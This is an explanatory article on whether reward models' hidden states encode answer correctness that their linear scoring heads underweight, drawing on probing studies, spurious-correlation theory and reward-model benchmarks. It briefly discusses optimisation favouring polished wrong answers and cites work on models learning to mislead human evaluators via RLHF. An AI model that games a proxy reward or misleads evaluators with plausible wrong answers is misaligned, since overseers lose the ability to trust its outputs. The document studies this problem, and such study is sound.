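# Whether reward models encode correctness that their scores ignore

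## How a reward model scores an answer and how a probe reads its hidden state

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give a response to a prompt a score, a single number that predicts how well people would like the response. Developers use the score to choose among candidate answers and to train chatbots. A probe is a much smaller classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activations to find out what information they contain. Reward models sometimes score a wrong answer higher than a right one, and researchers can use a probe to check whether the activations still distinguish the two.

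*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer is one plain sentence explaining that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, since it is metaphorically both alive and dead until someone observes it. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model, scored this answer 4.48. It scored a wrong answer 4.47 when the only error was naming quantum entanglement instead (a different phenomenon, in which the state of one particle affects another). Another version with the same error and an added phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. The physics error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while the added phrase raised it by 0.19.

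Those numbers don't show what happened inside the model. Its activations for the two answers may hardly differ in anything to do with physics. Or they may differ clearly, in a way a simple classifier could also detect on new examples, but the last step of the computation gives that difference almost no weight. Which explanation is right matters because developers optimise the score, both when they select answers and when they train a model to produce them. If a wrong answer scores higher, selection and training both push towards it, whatever the activations contain.

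### From text to score

A reward model joins the prompt and response into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Within a layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the final hidden state includes the sum of all the layers' outputs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model of typical size, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Nadaf (2026) works with this model in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models.

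Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token is therefore the one place where the hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and the whole response, and the score comes from there. An ordinary language model would use this final vector to predict the next token. A reward model has a reward head in place of that output layer: one weight vector $w_r$ and one constant $b$, which turn the hidden state $h$ into the score $r$:

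$$r = w_r \cdot h + b$$

The dot means that each of the 4,096 numbers in $h$ is multiplied by its own weight and the products are added up. The score depends on the model's computation only through this weighted sum, so it can miss information that the hidden state contains. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens during both training and scoring.

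### What the training labels record

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an early reward model of this kind. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons. They took a language model that could already summarise, added a linear head with random weights, and trained the model to predict which summary people chose.

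The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person chooses one answer over another to $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

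The wrong cat answer scores 0.18 higher than the right one, which the formula converts into a probability of about 0.46 that a person picks the right answer and 0.54 that they pick the wrong one. If an annotator picks the right answer, the loss is 0.79 and a training step raises that answer's score relative to the other. The loss has no term for correctness, so if the annotator picks the polished wrong answer, the loss is 0.61 and the step increases the wrong answer's lead.

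The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the constant $b$ cancels, as does anything that depends only on the prompt. A score of 4.48 is therefore not an absolute grade, and we learn little by comparing it with a score for another prompt. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, a convention that doesn't change any ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and the result as a proxy learned from comparisons.

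Reward models are still built in much the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one made by adding a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and training the model for a single pass on human preference pairs with the same loss.

The labels record a labeler's choice, and correctness is at most one reason for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators short of time may fall back on superficial features. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) roughly estimated how much different errors affect ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them from language models, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same texts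 from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the weights may not hold for mathematics or code, where errors may be easier to identify.

Some preference data are unrelated to correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, across 51 genres of writing. Its annotators selected pairs that differ in subjective quality but not in any objective respect. A reward model that predicts these preferences well is working as intended, but its score does not indicate whether an answer is right.

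### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which changes no weights. A language model samples N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. If the candidates are the two cat answers (N = 2) and URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores them, the system returns the incorrect one.

Training goes further, since it alters the language model that writes the answers. Stiennon and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point:

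$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it does not make high-scoring answers correct.

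### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks, under the rule that a probe must never influence the network it measures. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. To probe a language model or a reward model for correctness, a researcher would do the following:

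1. Collect questions, each with right and wrong answers, and label every answer against a checkable standard.
2. Run each question and answer through the model with its weights frozen, and store the hidden state $h$ at the last token.
3. Fit a weight vector $w_p$ and a constant $c$ so that $\sigma(w_p \cdot h + c)$ comes close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones.
4. Test the fitted probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

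*LUMOS* (2026) follows these steps almost exactly on ordinary language models. It takes one correct and one incorrect answer per question, fits a separate classifier at each layer, and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a development set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct item ranks above a randomly drawn incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The fourth step requires some care in deciding which data count as unseen. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which also studies ordinary language models, splits its data by question because hidden states from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, and a probe could otherwise score better just because it was trained on other states from that chain.

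Like the reward head, the probe in step 3 multiplies $h$ by a weight vector and adds a constant. The function $\sigma$ only rescales the result and doesn't change the ranking of answers. The reward head's weights $w_r$ are fitted to people's choices between answers, while the probe's weights $w_p$ are fitted to correctness labels. Freezing a reward model and refitting its head on pairs in which the chosen answer is always the correct one would therefore produce a correctness probe.

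Developers usually train the reward head together with the network beneath it, as *CRISP* (2026) does with two reward models built on Qwen3, so preference labels shape both the hidden state and the head's weights. Training a probe doesn't change the hidden state. A researcher can attach a probe to any layer, whereas the reward head reads only the last.

Most published probing work is on ordinary language models. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers that probe reward models. It freezes a reward model, replaces the reward head with a classifier, and trains the classifier on labels for six properties, including correctness and harmlessness. The correctness labels are graded ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, which is a looser standard than a reference answer or a test suite.

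### Correctness, truth, plausibility and harmlessness

A probe finds whatever its labels mark, so it matters which of several neighbouring properties the labels mark.

An answer is correct if it meets a checkable standard. For example, "Paris" is the correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" For a program, the standard may be a set of unit tests, which *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses to label its programs.

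A statement can be true and still be an incorrect answer, as "Lyon is a city in France" is to the question about the capital. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to judge factual errors regardless of the request and to mark irrelevance separately. The annotators still marked responses as less factual when they belonged to a different prompt, although the facts had not changed. Probes for truth usually work with standalone statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a linear classifier that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Such a classifier might not sort right answers from wrong ones, since a wrong answer can consist entirely of true sentences.

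Plausibility is how right an answer looks to a reader who does not check it. The longer cat answer is more plausible than its shorter version and just as wrong. Correctness can also improve without a similar gain in plausibility. In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained a language model with a reward that depended only on whether its answers were correct. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the reward gave the model no credit for a convincing explanation, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

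Harmlessness concerns the effects an answer might have. Accurate instructions in reply to "How to make a bomb?" would be correct but harmful, while a refusal would be harmless but wouldn't answer the question. Liu and colleagues count refusal as the better response to that question, but as the worse response when the user asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. A harmlessness label can therefore conflict with a correctness label on the same prompt, and a probe that detects harm well may be poor at detecting errors.

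In real answers, properties such as correctness and length tend to vary together. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, wrong one full of technical terms at −0.92. The model ranked the answers correctly, but the correct answer was also more concise, so we can't tell from the two scores which of these properties produced the ranking.

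### What it means for a hidden state to encode correctness

From here on, a hidden state encodes correctness if a simple classifier can recover the label from it on new items, with shortcuts such as answer length ruled out. The classifier has to be simple because, in the information-theoretic sense, the text of the question and answer usually already determines whether the answer is right. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can't add information to its input, but it can rearrange it. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which holds at least as much information as the visible picture but is much harder for a person to interpret. A sufficiently powerful classifier might work out whether the answer is right from a hidden state that contained little more than the text. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so we learn more about the state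 when it succeeds.

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Because researchers train the probe separately from the model, a good result establishes that the hidden state correlates with the label, but not whether the model's output depends on that information. He cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property was the same in every example, and found that probes could still recover the property even though it could not help with the task. Similarly, a reward model's hidden state could separate right from wrong answers without that separation affecting the score. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the score changes.

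Even if a reward model encodes correctness, it doesn't necessarily hold a belief about whether an answer is correct. The researcher supplies the labels, and the probe finds a direction in the activations that correlates with them. That direction might track correctness itself or something that usually accompanies it, such as how familiar a phrase is from the training text. A failed linear probe is also hard to interpret, because the information could be present in a form that no single weighted sum can pick out.

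## How a hidden state can hold correctness that the score does not follow

A reward model can score a wrong answer above a right one for five different reasons:

1. The model never computes the difference. Checking the answer may be too hard for it, or training may never have pushed it to check.
2. A middle layer separates right answers from wrong ones, but the last layer no longer does. A later layer can cancel the difference or bury it under larger changes. The difference may also stay at the token where the error occurs and never reach the last token, where the head could read it.
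3. The last hidden state separates right answers from wrong ones, but the head gives the difference almost no weight.
4. The head gives correctness a substantial weight, but plausibility moves the score more.
5. The head gives correctness a negative weight, so an answer loses points for being right. The score still carries the information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could correct for it.

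A new reward head could fix the last three problems, since the state it reads already contains the information. If the difference disappears after a middle layer, developers would have to read the score from an earlier layer or from other tokens. If the model never computes the difference, they would have to train the network itself.

### When plausibility outweighs correctness

Suppose that the last hidden state has only two coordinates, correctness and plausibility, and that the reward head has the weights $w_r = (1, 3)$ and no constant. It scores four answers as follows:

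| Answer | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | (1, 0.2) | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Wrong, polished | (0, 0.9) | 0 + 2.7 = 2.7 |
| Right, fairly polished | (1, 0.8) | 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 |
| Wrong, clumsy | (0, 0.3) | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

A probe with the weights (1, 0) would rank both right answers above both wrong ones. The head uses the same coordinate and adds one point for being right. But the polished wrong answer gets 2.1 more points for plausibility than the plain right one, so it scores 1.1 higher overall. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that lead into a probability of $\sigma(1.1) = 0.75$ that a person prefers the wrong answer.

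On a more ordinary pair, the fairly polished right answer and the clumsy wrong one, the same head scores the right answer 2.5 points higher. It misranks a pair only when the wrong answer is more plausible by over a third of a point. If such pairs are rare in a test set, the head will have high pairwise accuracy.

We also can't tell from ordinary pairs which problem a head has. A head with the weights (0.01, 3) gives correctness almost no weight, yet it ranks the ordinary pair correctly, by 2.41 to 0.9. A head with the weights (−1, 3) lowers the score for correctness and still ranks the pair correctly, by 1.4 to 0.9. All three heads rank the polished wrong answer above the plain right one.

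### Why preference training produces such a head

Annotators may give plausibility more weight than correctness. If they can't check a calculation, they judge it by how convincing it looks. The training loss is lowest when the head's predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose each answer. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point for correctness and three for plausibility. Given enough pairs, a head trained on these two coordinates will learn the same weights, (1, 3).

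Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a head changes during training. They compare two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model puts a linear head on the hidden state, like the models described so far. An implicit reward model has no such head. Its reward is $\beta \ln (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model before training, so it measures how much more likely the answer has become. For the explicit model, they hold the hidden states fixed and derive how one training step on a pair changes the score of any other answer:

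$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta \, g \; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})$ is near 1 when the model confidently ranks a pair wrong and near 0 when it confidently ranks the pair right. Each step subtracts the rejected state from the chosen state and adds a multiple of the result to $w_r$. The step does not depend on why the annotator chose the answer, so every difference between the two states changes the weights.

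The four answers in the table illustrate this effect for a head that starts with zero weights and trains on ten pairs. In six pairs, annotators choose the fairly polished right answer over the clumsy wrong one, and each pair pushes the weights for correctness and plausibility in the direction (1, 0.5). In the other four, they choose the polished wrong answer over the plain right one, and each pair pushes the weights in the direction (−1, 0.7). The pushes on correctness mostly cancel while those on plausibility add up, giving a total of (2, 5.8). After one step, the weights are already close to the example's 1-to-3 ratio.

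Longer training would make the ratio worse. Razin and colleagues prove that, if the states stay fixed and some head can rank every training pair as the annotators did, gradient descent gradually turns $w_r$ towards the max-margin separator. This is the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen answer at least one point above the rejected one. For the ten pairs it is about (0.17, 1.67), a ratio of 1 to 10, and it would be the same even if the annotators had picked the polished wrong answer only once. In practice a head probably stops well short of this limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained the last layer of image and text classifiers for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layer still had not converged to the max-margin separator.

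What a head learns therefore depends on the labels and on how the hidden states are arranged. Razin and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement by training explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, then paraphrasing the answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, presumably because a paraphrase has a similar hidden state. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so their rewards still separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but with the sign reversed, as in the fifth case above. This happens because an implicit reward depends on the exact tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another. Agreement is a much simpler property than correctness, though, so explicit models may not do as well when trained to prefer correct answers.

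When the labels do mark correctness, a reward model can learn a property that takes work to verify. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, each prompt described a graph, and the chosen answer was always a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. The rejected answer was an ordering of the vertices that was not a Hamiltonian cycle. Explicit reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, reached 98% accuracy on new graphs.

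#### When annotators do check

Plausibility can gain weight even if annotators judge only correctness. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple models in their theory, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Fitting a reward head to fixed hidden states is the same mathematical problem, so their result should apply there too. Let $\mu$ be the average of these differences and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their average products. As long as the differences in score are small, the best weights satisfy

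$$\Sigma w = 2\mu$$

Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with quality in the training data but doesn't contribute to quality. They find two ways such a feature can get a non-zero weight. Chosen answers may have more of it on average, or it may vary together with a feature that does matter and take on some of that feature's weight. More pairs from the same source won't remove either effect, because both are properties of the source.

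The result holds in general, except when annotators judge correctness alone and the hidden state records it exactly. The two effects then cancel, and plausibility gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with correctness. Plausibility does get weight once the state records correctness imperfectly. For example, if both properties have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the correctness coordinate has added noise of variance 3.2, solving the equation gives plausibility three times the weight of correctness, even though the annotators ignored plausibility. These weights make the best use of a noisy state on data like the training data, where plausibility is real evidence of correctness, but they can cause errors when the head scores answers that are polished and wrong.

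Moya and colleagues also trained language models with DPO to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while attributes such as lobby size only correlated with quality. The trained models chose correctly in 92% of pairs like those in training. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer correlated with quality and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. The researchers then added ties, pairs of equally good hotels that differed in the irrelevant attributes, and picked the winner at random. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed at 92%, while the other two figures rose from 74% to 83% and from 64% to 87%. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), explains that some ties help more than others because a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same reward.

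The method assumes that someone can recognise a tie. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong forum post about the hotel work, one participant considers the case where the best available label is how good an answer looks after careful inspection. Ties chosen by that label would reduce the weight on superficial polish, but couldn't take the model beyond what the inspection detects.

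Reward models may also learn simple features first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified classifier learns a spurious feature faster than the relevant one early in training if the spurious feature is strong and common enough. The result doesn't cover reward models, but it could matter for them because they often train for a single pass over the data, and fluency is probably easier to learn than the validity of a proof.

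### What image classifiers showed about retraining the last layer

The idea that a network can learn good features even when its head weights them badly comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that appeared to have learned the wrong thing. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network trained normally averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background.

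Kirichenko and colleagues froze the network, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The network already had the features needed to recognise the birds. The same procedure raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a language model, from 55.6% to 70.1% on classifying toxic comments and from 65.9% to 74.7% on judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Refitting a reward head on pairs labelled for correctness is the same kind of operation.

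They also tested when the features themselves are missing. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, and the bottom half determined the correct label. In some training sets the digit matched the label every time. Networks trained on these relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group when the two halves disagreed. A new classifier trained on the frozen features could still identify the bottom half if it showed other digits or clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. A network may therefore fail to learn a difficult property if an easy one predicts every label. Preference data are noisier than that, but labels from annotators who can't check for a subtle error also provide no training signal for detecting it.

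The clearest evidence that information can get lost before the last layer also comes from images. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces the problem in many image networks to a pooling step just before the last layer, which averages over all positions in the picture. This mixes information about the object and its background, previously held at different positions, into the same numbers. Retraining the pooling step together with the last layer lets the network select the relevant positions first. Reward models use attention rather than averaging to bring everything relevant to the last token, but a similar loss could happen there.

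Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found a related limit with photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. Nearly half of the benign cases in their training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. Activation maps, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate, suggested that some neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can't undo such a switch, because it happens in earlier layers.

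Hill and colleagues later asked why retraining works, since some earlier studies had reported gains even without balanced data. Using two image and two text datasets, they separately varied the share of rare combinations in the original training set and in the retraining set. Retraining helped substantially only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. If this holds for reward models, refitting the head on more of the same preference data won't help much. Developers would need pairs in which the correct answer is not the more plausible one, and they would need to know which answer is correct.

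A few methods already split a reward model's score in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which divides the reward into a quality part and a length part, then drops the length part when training a chatbot. This addresses one bias that developers can name and measure in advance. Plausibility is harder to separate because it has no simple measure like word count.

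### Why the angle between probe and head proves little

A correctness probe's direction can be compared with $w_r$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A low cosine does not by itself show that the score has little to do with correctness. In the two-coordinate example, the probe is (1, 0) and the head is (1, 3), so the cosine is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, but the score still rises with the coordinate that the probe reads.

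The cosine depends only on the weights, though, while the scores also depend on how the answers vary. Suppose that both coordinates have a variance of 1 across answers and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance of score and correctness is $1 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.8$, and the variance of the score is $1 + 9 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.6 = 13.6$. The correlation between score and correctness is therefore $2.8/\sqrt{13.6} \approx 0.76$. With the same two directions and different sets of answers, it could be almost anything:

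| Correlation of correctness with plausibility | Cosine of probe and head | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

*Selective Tie Learning* avoids this problem by using $w_s^{\top} \Sigma_{ss} w_s$ to measure how much a model relies on spurious features, where $w_s$ holds the weights on those features and $\Sigma_{ss}$ describes how much the features differ between paired answers. A large weight adds nothing to this measure if the paired answers never differ in that direction.

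A large cosine can also be misleading. With the noisy hidden state described earlier, a probe trained on correctness labels has the same problem as the head and learns the same 1-to-3 ratio. Their directions would be parallel, and both would tend to favour polished wrong answers.

Nadaf points out that in the decoder-only language models from which most reward models are built, a normalisation step rescales the final hidden state before it reaches the head, so the score is $w_r \cdot \text{LN}(h) + b$. If a researcher fits the probe to states from before this step, the probe's weights and the head's weights apply to differently scaled coordinates, and the angle between the two weight vectors is hard to interpret.

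The correlation also doesn't show whether the score follows correctness. In the example, plausibility contributes 1.8 of the covariance of 2.8. A head with the weights (0, 3), which gives correctness no weight, would still produce scores that have a correlation of 0.6 with correctness. If an answer becomes correct and its plausibility stays the same, the score from (1, 3) rises by one point, while the score from (0, 3) doesn't change.

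## What reward scores favour when a wrong answer looks right

A reward head that gives plausibility too much weight makes most of its errors on wrong answers that look right. If such errors were rare, a probe could improve little on the score, which would already rank most answers correctly.

### Accuracy on answers with checkable labels

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, built a benchmark in which most tasks give the reward model four answers to one prompt, only one of them right. Random scores would put the right answer first 25% of the time. Three parts of the benchmark are useful here:

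- **Mathematics** has 183 prompts, ranging from middle-school geometry to college calculus. The researchers checked every item by hand.
- **Factuality** has 475 prompts. Some answers came from language models instructed to make subtle factual errors, so they are wrong by design but meant to look right. The labels are less certain than in mathematics, because they come from two language models that had to agree.
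- **Focus** has 495 prompts. The wrong answers respond to a slightly different prompt, so they are off-topic or unhelpful.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of five leading reward models in June 2025:

| Reward model | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 86.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7 | 70.5 | 93.2 |
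| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 62.8 | 96.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 63.9 | 97.6 |

The last model is closely related to the one that scored the cat answers. It almost always picks the on-topic answer, which requires only comparing the answer with the prompt, but it fails to pick the right answer for more than a third of the mathematics prompts.

An accuracy of 70% with four answers means that the model misranks between 10% and 30% of the pairs of right and wrong answers. On each prompt where it fails, it scores at least one, and possibly all three, of the wrong answers above the right one.

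Some of these errors probably come from the base model rather than the reward head. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that mathematics scores depended mostly on the base model. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is strong at mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size. This suggests that many reward models misrank mathematics answers because they can't check them.

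Newer reward models score higher. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that compiles benchmark results, lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M with an average of 86.5 on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.7 for the best dedicated reward model in the 2025 table. The same model is listed at 96 on RM-Bench, the source of the cat example. These figures are second-hand, and the averages don't separate factuality and mathematics from easier tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* lists results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

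A reward model can also predict preferences well and still be poor at finding correct answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trained standard reward models on the same preference data from different base models, then tested them on held-out preference pairs and on RewardBench 2:

| Base model | Preference pairs (chance 50%) | Factuality (chance 25%) | Mathematics (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
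| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9 | 37.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 40.2 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 |

The smallest model predicted 84% of the preferences but chose mathematics answers no better than chance. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, preference accuracy rose by 3 points and factuality accuracy by 27. A model must therefore be able to decide most of the preference pairs without the ability that the factuality test requires.

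*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that separately measures how well reward models match human preferences and how well they identify correct answers. The preference part has 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, all with verifiable labels. The wrong answers are mistakes that language models made on their own, so the test is closer to best-of-N than one with planted errors. Its prompts come from existing benchmarks, though, and Malik and colleagues warn that reused prompts may be contaminated.

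*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, about 64%, for GPT-4o and top reward models on another test, JudgeBench, which has difficult answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and code. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure probably understates what current models can do.

### How scores respond to edited questions and solutions

Benchmark accuracy measures how often a reward model's scores are wrong, but not which features of an answer they depend on. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied those features by editing the text given to four open reward models for mathematics. One was an outcome reward model, which scores a complete solution. The other three were process reward models, which score every reasoning step, and the researchers used the score of the last step.

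All four models were trained on correctness labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct given the question. Their scores should therefore track correctness more closely than those of a reward model trained on human preferences.

Xu and colleagues made six kinds of edit:

- removing the question
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones
- replacing the question with a different one
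- removing the first half of the solution's steps
- removing the second half of the steps
- removing every step and leaving only the final answer

They sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how far each edit moved the score, in either direction. Removing the question moved it least. Among the edits to the question, using random numbers moved it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Among the deletions, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect. Removing the question also changed the ranking of solutions least, while removing the first half of the steps changed it much more.

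The researchers then used the scores of the edited inputs for best-of-N and checked whether the selected solution was right. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks for two of the reward models:

| What the reward model read | Skywork process model, 7B (N = 16) | Llama outcome model, 8B (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
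| Question removed | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Different question | 64.7 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume, but the table supports only part of this. With the outcome model, selection gained 10.4 points when the question was present and 7.4 when it was missing, so most of the gain came from the solution alone. But the gain disappeared when the solution was paired with a different question, so the model must compare the two when it has a question. When it has none, it can probably infer much of the problem from the working. The Skywork result is harder to interpret because selection gained only 3 points to begin with.

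The effect of random numbers isn't evidence that scores ignore correctness either. Changing the numbers in a question usually makes a right solution wrong, so a score that followed correctness perfectly would change a lot. Removing all the steps gives stronger evidence, because the score moves sharply even though a correct final answer is still correct without them. But the models learned from worked solutions, so the score may move because a bare answer looks unlike anything in their training data.

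The experiments also never compare a right solution with a more coherent wrong one. The most relevant case would be a solution that misreads the question but is otherwise flawless. A reward model that relies mainly on the working might give it a high score, but Xu and colleagues didn't test such pairs separately.

### Process reward models that miss errors in fluent reasoning

The models in Xu and colleagues' study may be unusually weak. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* lists F1 scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. F1 combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, and is low if either is low. Three models that appear to be the study's process models have average F1 scores of 26.6, 36.4 and 42.1, while a larger and more recent process model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reaches 78.3.

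Both models also do worse on harder problems. The 7B Skywork model scores 70.8 on grade-school problems and 22.9 on olympiad problems. The 72B Qwen model falls much less, from 87.3 to 74.3.

Accuracy on wrong solutions drops further when the subject changes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports results on MR-Ben, which covers several subjects. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in per cent:

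| Subject | Accuracy on wrong solutions | Accuracy on right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5 | 71.1 |
| Chemistry | 26.8 | 75.1 |
| Physics | 24.4 | 71.8 |
| Medicine | 14.0 | 73.2 |
| Biology | 13.2 | 86.1 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 73.1 |

Outside mathematics, the model accepts most right solutions but handles few wrong ones correctly. Tests of this kind usually require a model to locate the first wrong step, so some failures may come from flagging a different step. A lenient threshold could also produce this pattern. A model that scores wrong steps 0.8 and right steps 0.9 would accept both at a threshold of 0.5, even though it ranks them correctly.

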